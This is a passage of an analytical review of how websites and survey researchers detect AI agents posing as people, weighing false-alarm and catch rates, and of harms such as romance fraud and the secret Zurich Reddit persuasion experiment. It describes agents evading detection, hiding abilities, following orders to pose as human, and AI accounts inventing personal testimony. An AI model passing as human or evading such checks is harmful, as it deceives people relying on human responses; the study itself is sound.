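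Behaviour differed much more. Some agents filled in a whole text field at once, and others left only a few thousandths of a second between keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly.

But a perfect score in this test doesn't establish that the false-alarm rate is close to zero. A fifth of 546 is about 109 human sessions. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$ and errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 109 sessions is $(1-f)^{109}$. This is still 5% when $f$ is 2.7%, so the result is compatible with a rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, if agents made 1% of a site's visits and the classifier caught every one, only 27% of the visits it flagged would be from agents.

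The 109 sessions may also be weaker evidence than they appear. The paper describes an 80–20 split between training and test data, but no step to keep each student's sessions together. With about ten sessions per student, a random split would put sessions from almost every student in both sets, so the classifier would be tested on students whose typing it had already learned. Someone with an unusual way of using a computer would be more likely to be mistaken for an AI agent by a classifier that had not been trained on their sessions. Even if the test had used 56 new people and produced no mistakes, a false-alarm rate of 5% would remain possible.

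The participants were also all undergraduates. The experiment can't show how often the classifier would flag an older person who types with one finger, or someone whose password manager fills in a form instantly, as some of the agents did.

The results for unfamiliar tasks are probably a better guide to how a detector would perform on another website. With behaviour alone, F1 fell to 0.63 when the classifier had never seen the flight-booking task. Adding browser features kept F1 at 0.93 or above, but the same computers had run all three tasks, so the classifier could still recognise the machines. Browser features would help less if the same agents visited from new machines.

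A site that has to decide before it shows a page can't use most of this evidence, because it takes time to collect. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and the behavioural one needed about three. Kang and colleagues report no errors on complete sessions from six agents, but an F1 only somewhat above 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests.

In Wang's experiment, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only Manus. They also stopped some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks. The comparison with FP-Agent's seven out of seven is tilted in FP-Agent's favour, because it had trained on the same agents. The comparison is also little guide to Cloudflare's best detector, since AIMultiple notes that the full scoring system comes only with a paid add-on for large customers.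 It does show what a small website gets from the free settings for blocking AI bots.

### What the vendors measure

*Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, by Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, compares five detection products that work mostly in the background, including one from the company they founded, Roundtable. Simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents each carried out five tasks, such as signing up for an account or writing a review. Each product faced 150 sessions, a third of them by AI agents. The products caught between 33% and 87% of the bots. Roundtable's Proof of Human caught the most, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, which also use behaviour. FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which rely mainly on the device and the network, caught the fewest.

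This ranking doesn't show that reCAPTCHA is better than Turnstile at telling humans from agents, because it may simply flag more visitors of both kinds. Its older version gave a puzzle to up to 29% of people. Only a test on people could settle this, and Roundtable acknowledges that the benchmark didn't measure false positives. The benchmark also used agents in their default configurations, with no one trying to evade the products.

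Hardy and Agrawal counted a bot as caught whenever hCaptcha showed it a puzzle, unless an AI agent solved it. Many agents refused to attempt the puzzles, though most could solve them easily when they tried. Some of hCaptcha's catch rate therefore came from these refusals, and an operator planning fraud would want an agent that doesn't refuse.

hCaptcha judges its own product by a different measure. It says that its customers regularly saw total attack volume fall by 70 to 90% in 2026, and that its puzzles have evolved "in lockstep" with AI models. Much of an attack may come from simple scripts, which are easier to stop than AI agents, and some attackers will move to another site as soon as they meet any resistance. A fall in attack volume is useful to a customer, but it isn't a catch rate, and it leaves out the people who met a puzzle and went away.

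Resemble AI, another vendor, reported even lower rates for competing products, with six bot-detection tools catching between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised AI agents, while its own RAD-S1 flagged at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, points out that the company gave neither a sample size nor a false-alarm rate for people. If agents make 1% of visits, about 17% of RAD-S1's flags are correct at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 99% are correct at a rate of 0.01%.

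Some vendors do state a false-alarm rate, and DataDome advertises one below 0.01%. To support such a figure with a direct test, a company would need about 30,000 sessions by known people with no false alarms, more than 50 times as many as the students supplied. A live site has plenty of traffic, but the company doesn't know which visitors are human. It can count people who complain or who pass a puzzle after being flagged, but it can't tell a person who leaves after being blocked from a bot that gave up. A rate calculated from those counts will tend to be too low.

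Small differences in the false-alarm rate affect many people. Cloudflare serves 7.6 billion challenges a day (*The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, 2026). If half of them went to people, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would mean 380,000 wrongly stopped visits a day, and a rate of 2.7%, which FP-Agent's test can't rule out, would mean about 100 million.

### Will behavioural traces last?

None of the agents in Wang's experiment moved the pointer between clicks, which made them easy to recognise. This has more to do with how developers built those products than with the limits of AI. An agent that books flights for its owner doesn't need to move a pointer the way a hand does. Developers who want their agents to avoid detection have a reason to add such movement, so sites would probably catch a smaller share of those agents than of the ordinary ones tested.

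A check can also look at the way a visitor solves a problem. In *HLL*, Song and colleagues repeated eight of their puzzle families with an extra rule that the clicks and drags had to be consistent with working out the answer. Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, GPT-5.4's from 66% to 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71% to 45%. The experiment tested only models, so it gives no false-alarm rate. People might fail the check too, because they also click in the wrong place, change their minds and guess.

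In *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 150 runs in total. On 13 tasks the agents scored about as well as the people. For those tasks, a classifier given only the scores had an average AUC of 0.55, little better than guessing. A classifier given information about how each participant did the task, such as whether they repeated a choice after a win, reached 0.88. On two CAPTCHAs, for example, people and agents were equally accurate but clicked the tiles in different orders.

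An AUC of 0.88 is good for a task that takes less than a minute, but not good enough for blocking visitors. Under the bell-curve model, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of people would catch only about a quarter of the agents. Combining several tasks would be more accurate but would take every visitor longer.

The researchers then tried to make models behave more like people, using three tasks that can be presented as text. They measured how far each model's average behaviour lay from the human average, in standard deviations:

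| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 1.07–1.65 |
| Centaur, trained on over 10 million human decisions | 0.44 |
| Models trained to copy people's choices on the same task | 0.40 |
| Models also trained to match the measured traits on the same task | 0.22 |
| The last two kinds of model, on a different task | 0.62–0.66 |

A classifier that had never seen Centaur mistook it for a person in 44% of runs, compared with at most 20% for the ordinary agents. Imitating people thus helps an agent pass as human, and it helps most when the developer knows which traits the detector measures. Much of the benefit disappears when the task changes. Defenders can therefore stay ahead by keeping secret which traits they measure and by introducing new tasks faster than developers can collect human examples of them.

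Three of the four researchers, including Hardy and Agrawal, work for Proof of Human, which benefits if this strategy succeeds. Their evidence also concerns choices in psychological tasks, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to imitate typing or mouse movement. Websites record a lot of both, and a developer could collect human examples without knowing what any particular site measures.

hCaptcha expects differences between models and people to stay useful for detection "for years to come". That is possible even if every trace now in use disappears, because detectors can look for new ones. But each new trace also has to be one that nearly all people share. As agents come closer to typical human behaviour, a detector that keeps its catch rate high will flag more of the people who are least typical. Websites seldom know which of their visitors those are. Survey companies are better placed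 to find out, because they can run the same check on agents they control and on participants they have reason to believe are human.

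## Online surveys, where both errors have been measured

Survey researchers have tested checks on both AI agents and people. The best of these checks catch nearly all ordinary agents and wrongly flag at most a few percent of people. Researchers still disagree about how many participants on commercial survey platforms are agents, partly because the checks flag hardly more participants on the better platforms than they would if every participant were human.

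### An agent that passes attention checks

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that fills in online questionnaires by itself. Software reads each page, turning pictures and sound into text. It sends the questions to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in most of the tests, along with an invented person's age, income and education and all earlier answers. The model picks an answer, and the software enters it after a plausible reading time, with simulated mouse movements and occasional typing mistakes.

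The agent answered 20 attention checks 300 times each. Attention checks are questions with an obvious right answer, meant to expose careless people and simple scripts. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, so the checks caught it about 0.2% of the time. People fail them more often than that through ordinary lapses, so a researcher who discards everyone who fails will mostly discard people.

Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in FORTRAN or reciting the US Constitution. The agent hid its ability by declining 97.7% of them. But it named 75% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

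A few such agents could affect a close poll. Using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each, Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses (roughly 0.6% to 3.3% of a sample) could have changed which candidate was ahead. The fake responses would all have to favour the same candidate, which is unlikely if the agents belong to unconnected people earning a dollar per survey.

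In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's capable agent isn't evidence that such agents are common. Westwood gave his agent a link to his own survey. An agent on a commercial platform would also need an account that passes identity checks and builds up a believable history. They distinguish three cases that they say Westwood conflated: people who get a chatbot's help with some answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a platform with no person involved. Westwood demonstrated only the second. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five writers works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

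The distinction is sound, but account checks protect much better against someone opening thousands of accounts than against a verified participant who lets an agent do the work. Finding out how often either happens requires measuring it on the platforms themselves.

### Correcting the flagged share

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, a range of AI agents, and 893 respondents from seven online platforms. More than 16% of the people surveyed in person failed some of the tests. Without that comparison, the same failures online would have looked like evidence of AI.

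The researchers kept five tests that fewer than 2% of these people failed. One checked for typing that was too fast, too regular or pasted in unnatural ways. Another was a reverse shibboleth in several parts. Two used instructions in transparent text, which a person can't see but an agent reading the page's code can. The last was Google's reCAPTCHA v3. Anyone who failed any of the five counted as potential AI. This rule flagged every run of the commercial agents ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus when they had simple instructions, and 2.4% of the people tested in person.

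On the platforms, it flagged between 6% and 41% of respondents. Some of those are false alarms, and the correction is simple. If $b$ is the true share of agents, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the flagged share $q$ is made up of caught agents and wrongly flagged people:

$$q = b\,c + (1-b)\,f$$

Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{q - f}{c - f}$$

For Prolific, with a perfect catch rate, this is (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or 3.7%. The last column of the table shows the result of the same correction for each platform.

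| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five | Estimated share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% | – |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
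| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The correction also implies that about two in five flagged respondents on Prolific would be people, compared with fewer than one in 25 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). A researcher who deletes every flagged response would therefore lose some honest participants on Prolific, the cleanest platform, but hardly any on MTurk, the worst.

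These estimates are much less precise than their decimal places imply. With 200 respondents from Prolific and 211 people in person, chance alone means the share of agents on Prolific could be anywhere from zero to nearly 8%. The difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant. The data therefore don't establish that AI has significantly penetrated Prolific, although Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary in the same journal, conclude that this is true of all the major platforms.

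The 2.4% false-alarm rate may also be too low for people at home. Few participants will look up an answer or paste in text they wrote elsewhere with a research assistant nearby, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that online participants may do so and fail the tests. If 6% of honest people at home failed, the estimate for Prolific would fall to zero, while the estimate for MTurk would fall only to 37%. The researchers also picked the five tests using the same 211 people on whom they measured the false-alarm rate, which tends to make the rate look slightly lower than it is.

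A lower catch rate would raise the estimates. The tests flagged only 67% of runs when Atlas had a person's help and more detailed instructions on avoiding detection, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed to the low rate. If every agent on the platforms were that hard to catch, the estimates would be 5.6% for Prolific and 60% for MTurk.

### When careless people count as bots

Ignoring the false-alarm rate, $f$, can lead researchers to classify almost a whole sample as bots. In 2022, the psychologists Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses to their MTurk questionnaire came from humans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, they used raw data, included people who didn't finish, and treated failed attention checks as a sign of a bot. In effect, they assumed that $f$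 was zero. In a 2024 reply, Cuskley and Sulik pointed out that people fail such checks at similar rates, especially in a long, dull and badly paid survey.

Jaffe, Litman and colleagues (2026) investigated who was giving answers like these. In studies between 2018 and 2023, they showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk respondents with a record of poor data. Of these respondents, 96% used the Indian English name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The researchers then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews, and people attended. Many spoke little English and were earning money by answering surveys meant for Americans. Excluding them from a survey of Americans is reasonable, but calling them bots is a false alarm. It also leads researchers to the wrong remedy, because a test for software won't stop a person who is lying about where they live.

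Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against both kinds of bad data, so he has no obvious reason to prefer one explanation. The picture test and the interviews are also much stronger evidence than a failed attention check. But both date from before AI agents were widely available, so they can't show how many agents are on MTurk now.

### A study that found almost no agents

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. In the latest version, they report that an automated check of the respondent's software environment flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on any other platform. Gordon works for Prolific, which developed the check and paid for the study.

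In a trial, the check caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Because the sample was small, the true false-alarm rate could still be a few percent, as with FP-Agent's perfect score. Here it could be up to about 2.4%, so if the check flags 1% or less of the responses to a survey, all of the flagged responses could be from people.

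If the check wrongly flagged 2.4% of ordinary participants, it would have flagged at least about that share on every platform in the main study. It flagged 1% or less, so its false-alarm rate on those participants can't be much above 1%. If it catches nearly every agent, agents make up between zero and about 1% of participants on those platforms.

That condition is harder to confirm. The 125 surveys came from just five agents, run 25 times each: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one that Prolific built. Researchers can learn little from these runs about an agent that controls the browser in some other way. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to work on the study, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results because Prolific hasn't given outside researchers access to the check.

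Gordon's team also argues that even the responses it flagged mostly didn't come from AI agents. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of old survey scripts, whereas three chatbots that the team ran through the survey outscored people on nearly all measures of quality. This is good evidence about the flagged responses on MTurk, but it can't reveal agents that the check missed, since those would look like excellent participants.

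### Why the studies disagree

Both studies found far more agents on MTurk than on the other platforms, and few or none on Prolific. They differ most on the platforms in between. Zhang's tests flagged 19.6% of respondents from Qualtrics and 14.3% from Clickworker, while Gordon's check flagged 1% or less on every platform except MTurk, including the marketplaces that pool participants from many suppliers. A false-alarm rate of 2.4% is too small to explain that gap.

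Many of the Prolific respondents flagged as potential AI were probably people using chatbots. Someone who copies a question into ChatGPT may also copy an instruction hidden in transparent text, then choose the answer it asks for. They can also fail the typing test by pasting the chatbot's reply into the survey. On Prolific, the typing test flagged only 1.5% of respondents, and most of the rise to 6% came when the researchers added a hidden instruction to choose a particular answer. Gordon's team did find people using AI for open-ended and difficult questions, but didn't count them as agents. The same participant could therefore be counted as potential AI in one study and as a person in the other.

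The choice of participants matters too. Gordon's participants had high approval ratings from earlier work and may be less likely to hand a survey to an agent. His team also found that the quality of human answers varied widely between platforms and was lowest on marketplaces. If marketplace participants are also more likely to paste text or look things up, Zhang's false-alarm rate would be highest on the platforms where the two studies differ most. Running both sets of checks on the same respondents would show whether they flag the same people.

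A third study shows how much the result can depend on the definition of AI help. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded copying and pasting in a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected AI help if a participant copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk.

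The rule has no measured error rates, because Xu and Malkin didn't know who had used AI, and they designed the rule after looking at the same responses. But most of the participants it flagged were probably people. Only 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, while all the chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect these participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

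On MTurk, the studies flagged 11–16% of respondents when testing for automated software, 41% when testing for any of five signs of AI, and 84% when testing for any sign of AI help. The surveys took place at different times with different participants, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so the highest rates are a poor guide to the surveys researchers run now.

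In an opinion survey, a written answer copied entirely from ChatGPT may be as useless as one from an agent, but the distinction still affects how to prevent it. A polite request may work on a person who was only trying to save effort. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to answer without AI and found no suspected use, though with so few people the drop from 8% could be chance.

### Which checks catch which agents

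In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 people from Prolific. Five used Nanobrowser, a free browser extension, and three of those five ran on models that anyone can download. The other four agents were commercial products. All nine were told to pose as a person of a given age and sex.

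No single check caught every agent:

| Check | Share of runs caught |
|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a tiny box | 100% for the five Nanobrowser agents, 0% for the rest |
| Attempts to paste | 100% for Comet and GPT Agent, 0% for the rest |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 100% for Browser Use and Manus, 60% for GPT Agent, 0–30% for the rest |
| Invisible checkbox | 3–100%, depending on the agent |
| Cloudflare | 0% for all nine |

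The first three checks together would have caught all 360 runs. Cloudflare stopped a tenth agent, Skyvern, in the pilot, so its result of zero in the experiment is partly due to which agents were included.

Rilla and colleagues don't say how many of the people would have failed each check, and for pasting the number could be high. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some were presumably using AI, but a check that discards nearly half a sample is unusable even if it catches every agent. For this reason, Xu and Malkin counted only repeated or lengthy copying and pasting.

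Open-ended answers separated the agents from people best, according to Rilla and colleagues. They used a language model to turn each answer into 1,024 numbers, and measured how far the agents' average lay from the human average:

$$D = \sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_n^2}$$

The terms $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the gaps between the human and agent averages for each of the $n$ numbers, in standard deviations. The median distance was 21 for the fully open agents and 16 for the commercial ones, far larger than for timing or ratings.

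Part of that advantage comes from the formula. A timing or a rating is a single number, so $n$ is 1, while a text is represented by 1,024 numbers whose differences add up. If agents and people differ by half a standard deviation on every number, $D$ is 0.5 for a timing and 16 for a text. Text may well be the best evidence, since good detectors of AI writing exist, but these distances aren't error rates. A text check would also flag people who had a chatbot write their answer.

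Asking respondents whether they used AI works on some agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran the browser agents of Google, Anthropic and Perplexity through their survey 270 times. Google's Gemini refused every time. Claude and Perplexity finished 63 surveys and reported using AI in 61 of them. They refused to continue more often when told to avoid detection, completing nine of 60 surveys, compared with 24 of 60 when told only to fill it in. When the survey included a request to answer without AI, Claude refused all 30 times.

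An operator can prevent most of these admissions with a better prompt or another model. In Rilla's experiment, where the agents had orders to protect their human identity, eight of the nine admitted using AI in at most 8% of runs. The question is very easy to include, but it mainly catches agents whose operators aren't trying hard to cheat.

Another approach is to test for something that people see and models don't. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025), in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, hid a number in a moving pattern of random black and white dots. The number has the same texture as its background, so it can't be seen in any single frame, but people notice that it moves differently. Of 182 people in an online survey, 181 read it correctly, in an average of 11 seconds including the instructions. GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every time, even after the researchers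 explained how the number was hidden.

One failure in 182 is a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and the true rate could be as high as 3%. The catch rate is much less certain, because the researchers tried only two models, both more than a year old, on a single hidden number. They have published the code that makes the puzzles, so an agent's developer could write a program to solve them by comparing frames. Bleeker and Gotsch advise a warning before the test, because nobody has established whether the flickering could cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. The test also excludes people who can't see it.

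How much an agent's designer knows about the tests may matter more than any of these tricks. Zhang's team asked independent experts to build agents that could finish the survey undetected. Six agents built without knowledge of the tests were caught every time. A seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, passed the four tests it attempted on every run. Its designer skipped reCAPTCHA to avoid breaking browsers' terms of use.

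That last agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to think few such agents are in use. But Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that agents are getting cheaper. Several in Rilla's experiment were already cheap. Browser Use cost about 5 cents per survey, and the fully open agents cost only electricity for anyone with a suitable computer. These cheap agents still failed at least one check, so for now the cost of evading the checks protects surveys, rather than the cost of answering.

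Publishing a test lets others measure its error rates, but also shows operators of AI agents how to pass it. Zhang's team published its materials and advises researchers to keep changing their tests. Prolific kept its check private, which makes it harder to evade but leaves everyone else relying on the company's own trial for its error rates.

### The Bot Olympics

An independent referee could measure the error rates of a secret check without revealing how it works. CloudResearch has set up a contest that works this way with researchers at MIT. *The Bot Olympics* offers $50,000 to anyone whose agent gets past the company's detection. MIT mixes responses from 500 verified people and 500 runs of an agent, and only MIT knows which is which. Each detector sorts the responses, and MIT publishes both error rates. CloudResearch plans to repeat the contest every three months.

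If a detector wrongly flagged none of 500 people, its false-alarm rate would very probably be below 0.6%, a much tighter limit than Prolific's trial provides. CloudResearch's trial was about the same size, but the company was testing its own product.

After two webinars in May 2026, CloudResearch said it expected MIT's results within weeks. In July, *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026), a company presentation, described the first round as still under way and gave no figures. The company's claim that it catches every commercially available agent with no false positives therefore still rests on its own tests.

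CloudResearch compares the prize to the $1 million that the magician James Randi offered for proof of paranormal powers, and says that an unclaimed prize would be strong evidence that undetectable agents don't exist. The evidence would be weaker than that, because someone who could profit from an undetectable agent for years has little reason to give it to the people who build detectors. The measured error rates would be more useful, particularly if later rounds include agents whose designers have had time to study the detectors.

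## The harm done when an AI agent passes as a person

Many agents that pass as people do no harm. If an agent compares running shoe prices for someone and every shop takes it for a human visitor, the shops serve a few extra pages and may gain a customer. Passing as a person does harm when someone relies on the other party being human and would have acted differently had they known, as with a survey response that came from an agent. In other cases, the damage would have been the same if the agent had announced itself or if a person had done the same thing.

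*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a chatbot that improved debate by widening the range of arguments people made. It worked about equally well with and without an AI label, so its operators had nothing to gain from hiding that it was an AI.

### Fraud and romance scams

A romance scammer courts the victim, often for weeks, then asks for money. An AI agent that does this depends on passing as a person, because few people who would send money to a partner in trouble would send it to a program. Other frauds depend on this much less. For example, a customer of a fake shop loses the same amount whether or not the assistant in the chat window admits to being an AI, because the lie is about the shop. Fraudsters can also disguise an agent as another company's well-known agent, which is a problem for identification schemes.

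Human scammers told all these lies before language models existed. AI agents mainly change how many victims one operator can reach. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the supply of human workers used to limit scams. Suppose a person can keep up 20 conversations at once and succeeds in 1% of them. Someone running 2,000 agents, each holding one conversation, would find 50 times as many victims even if the agents succeeded only half as often.

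The relevant measure of the harm from missed agents in romance fraud is the losses that would not have happened without agents. Total losses don't measure this because they include money lost to human scammers. Victims' reports can't fully separate the two, since a victim who never learns what wrote the messages can't report that it was an AI.

Hackenburg's team measured how well AI persuades strangers to give money to an honest cause. Participants in one experiment received a £1 bonus and chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, without being told which. They could then give any part of the bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, although the fundraisers' firm had collected money for that charity for seven years. This shows that AI can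 persuade people to give money as well as to agree. But giving up to £1 to a famous charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger, so the result can't be used to estimate fraud.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind, which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion.

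The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. Software picked posts that needed no knowledge of recent events and assigned each at random to one of three kinds of reply. Language models wrote the generic replies from the post alone. For personalised replies, they also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content before it appeared.

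The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. Many relied on made-up personal histories. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The model labelled 43% as claiming a personal identity and 65% as appealing to first-hand experience.

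The draft reports how often the comments earned a delta:

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

These rates probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded the more than half that were later deleted. The Decoder counts 137 deltas over the whole experiment, or about 8% of all comments, which is lower than any of the three AI rates in the table. The comparison with people is fair only if the human rate also excludes deleted posts. Even 8% would be well above the human rate of 3%, but each AI comment was chosen over 15 alternatives, while the human rate includes hasty comments from casual users. Guessing people's personal details made no measurable difference.

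The experiment also can't show whether secrecy helped, because none of the AI comments were disclosed as AI-written. The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

According to the draft, users of the forum "never raised concerns" that an AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules restrict such accusations and some users may have kept quiet about their suspicions. The moderators had to make an exception before people could discuss the fake accounts.

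Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*. If it removed them because it had recognised them as automated, it caught 62% of the accounts. But the only reason Reddit gave was that they broke its terms of service, and it isn't clear when it removed them.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum in April. They objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but said the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered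 legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers decided not to publish, and Reddit said it had improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo reported that a data-protection official was concerned about user profiling.

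People come to Change My View to hear opposing arguments, and a sound argument would have been just as sound with an AI label. But the comments containing invented testimony misled readers in a way that a labelled AI could not have, because a survivor's account of abuse is evidence about abuse only if the survivor exists.

### Does secrecy make AI more persuasive?

Hackenburg's team ran three other experiments, in which people rated a British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. In the first two, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved them by 8. When the researchers surveyed participants again, typically 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen to about 2 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

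The participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person, but many may have guessed, because the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, people rated it as more human-like, but it lost about 4 points of its effect and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. To pass as human in a live chat, an agent therefore has to give up its advantage over the best human persuaders, though it can still be as persuasive as they are. It doesn't have to do so on a forum, where the Zurich comments had a median length of 226 words and nobody expects a reply within seconds.

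Several experiments have tested how people respond to messages they believe come from an AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports on one with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by an AI or by a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found much the same in conversations. Hiding the AI may even backfire in some circumstances. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought an AI had written it.

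Hiding the purpose of a conversation seems to matter much more than hiding that one party is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without any label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The shift fell to 6.3 when the researchers also revealed that the chatbot was trying to persuade people and showed them its instructions.

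The label had little chance to make a difference because at least 98% of participants in every group recognised the chatbot as an AI. The experiment therefore doesn't test what would happen if people learned that a supposed person was a machine. It does show that people can know they are talking to an AI and still miss what it is trying to do. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports the same problem in shopping. In its experiments with 2,012 people, chatbots steered customers towards sponsored products mostly without their noticing, and labels did little to help them notice.

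A longer experiment found that covert persuasion had very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

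The covert campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect may have been zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from chance, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

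The two groups didn't receive the same argument, so the 21-fold difference doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. Those mentions had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but most covert mentions were days or weeks old when they measured the covert effect. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to mention basic income within the last day, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

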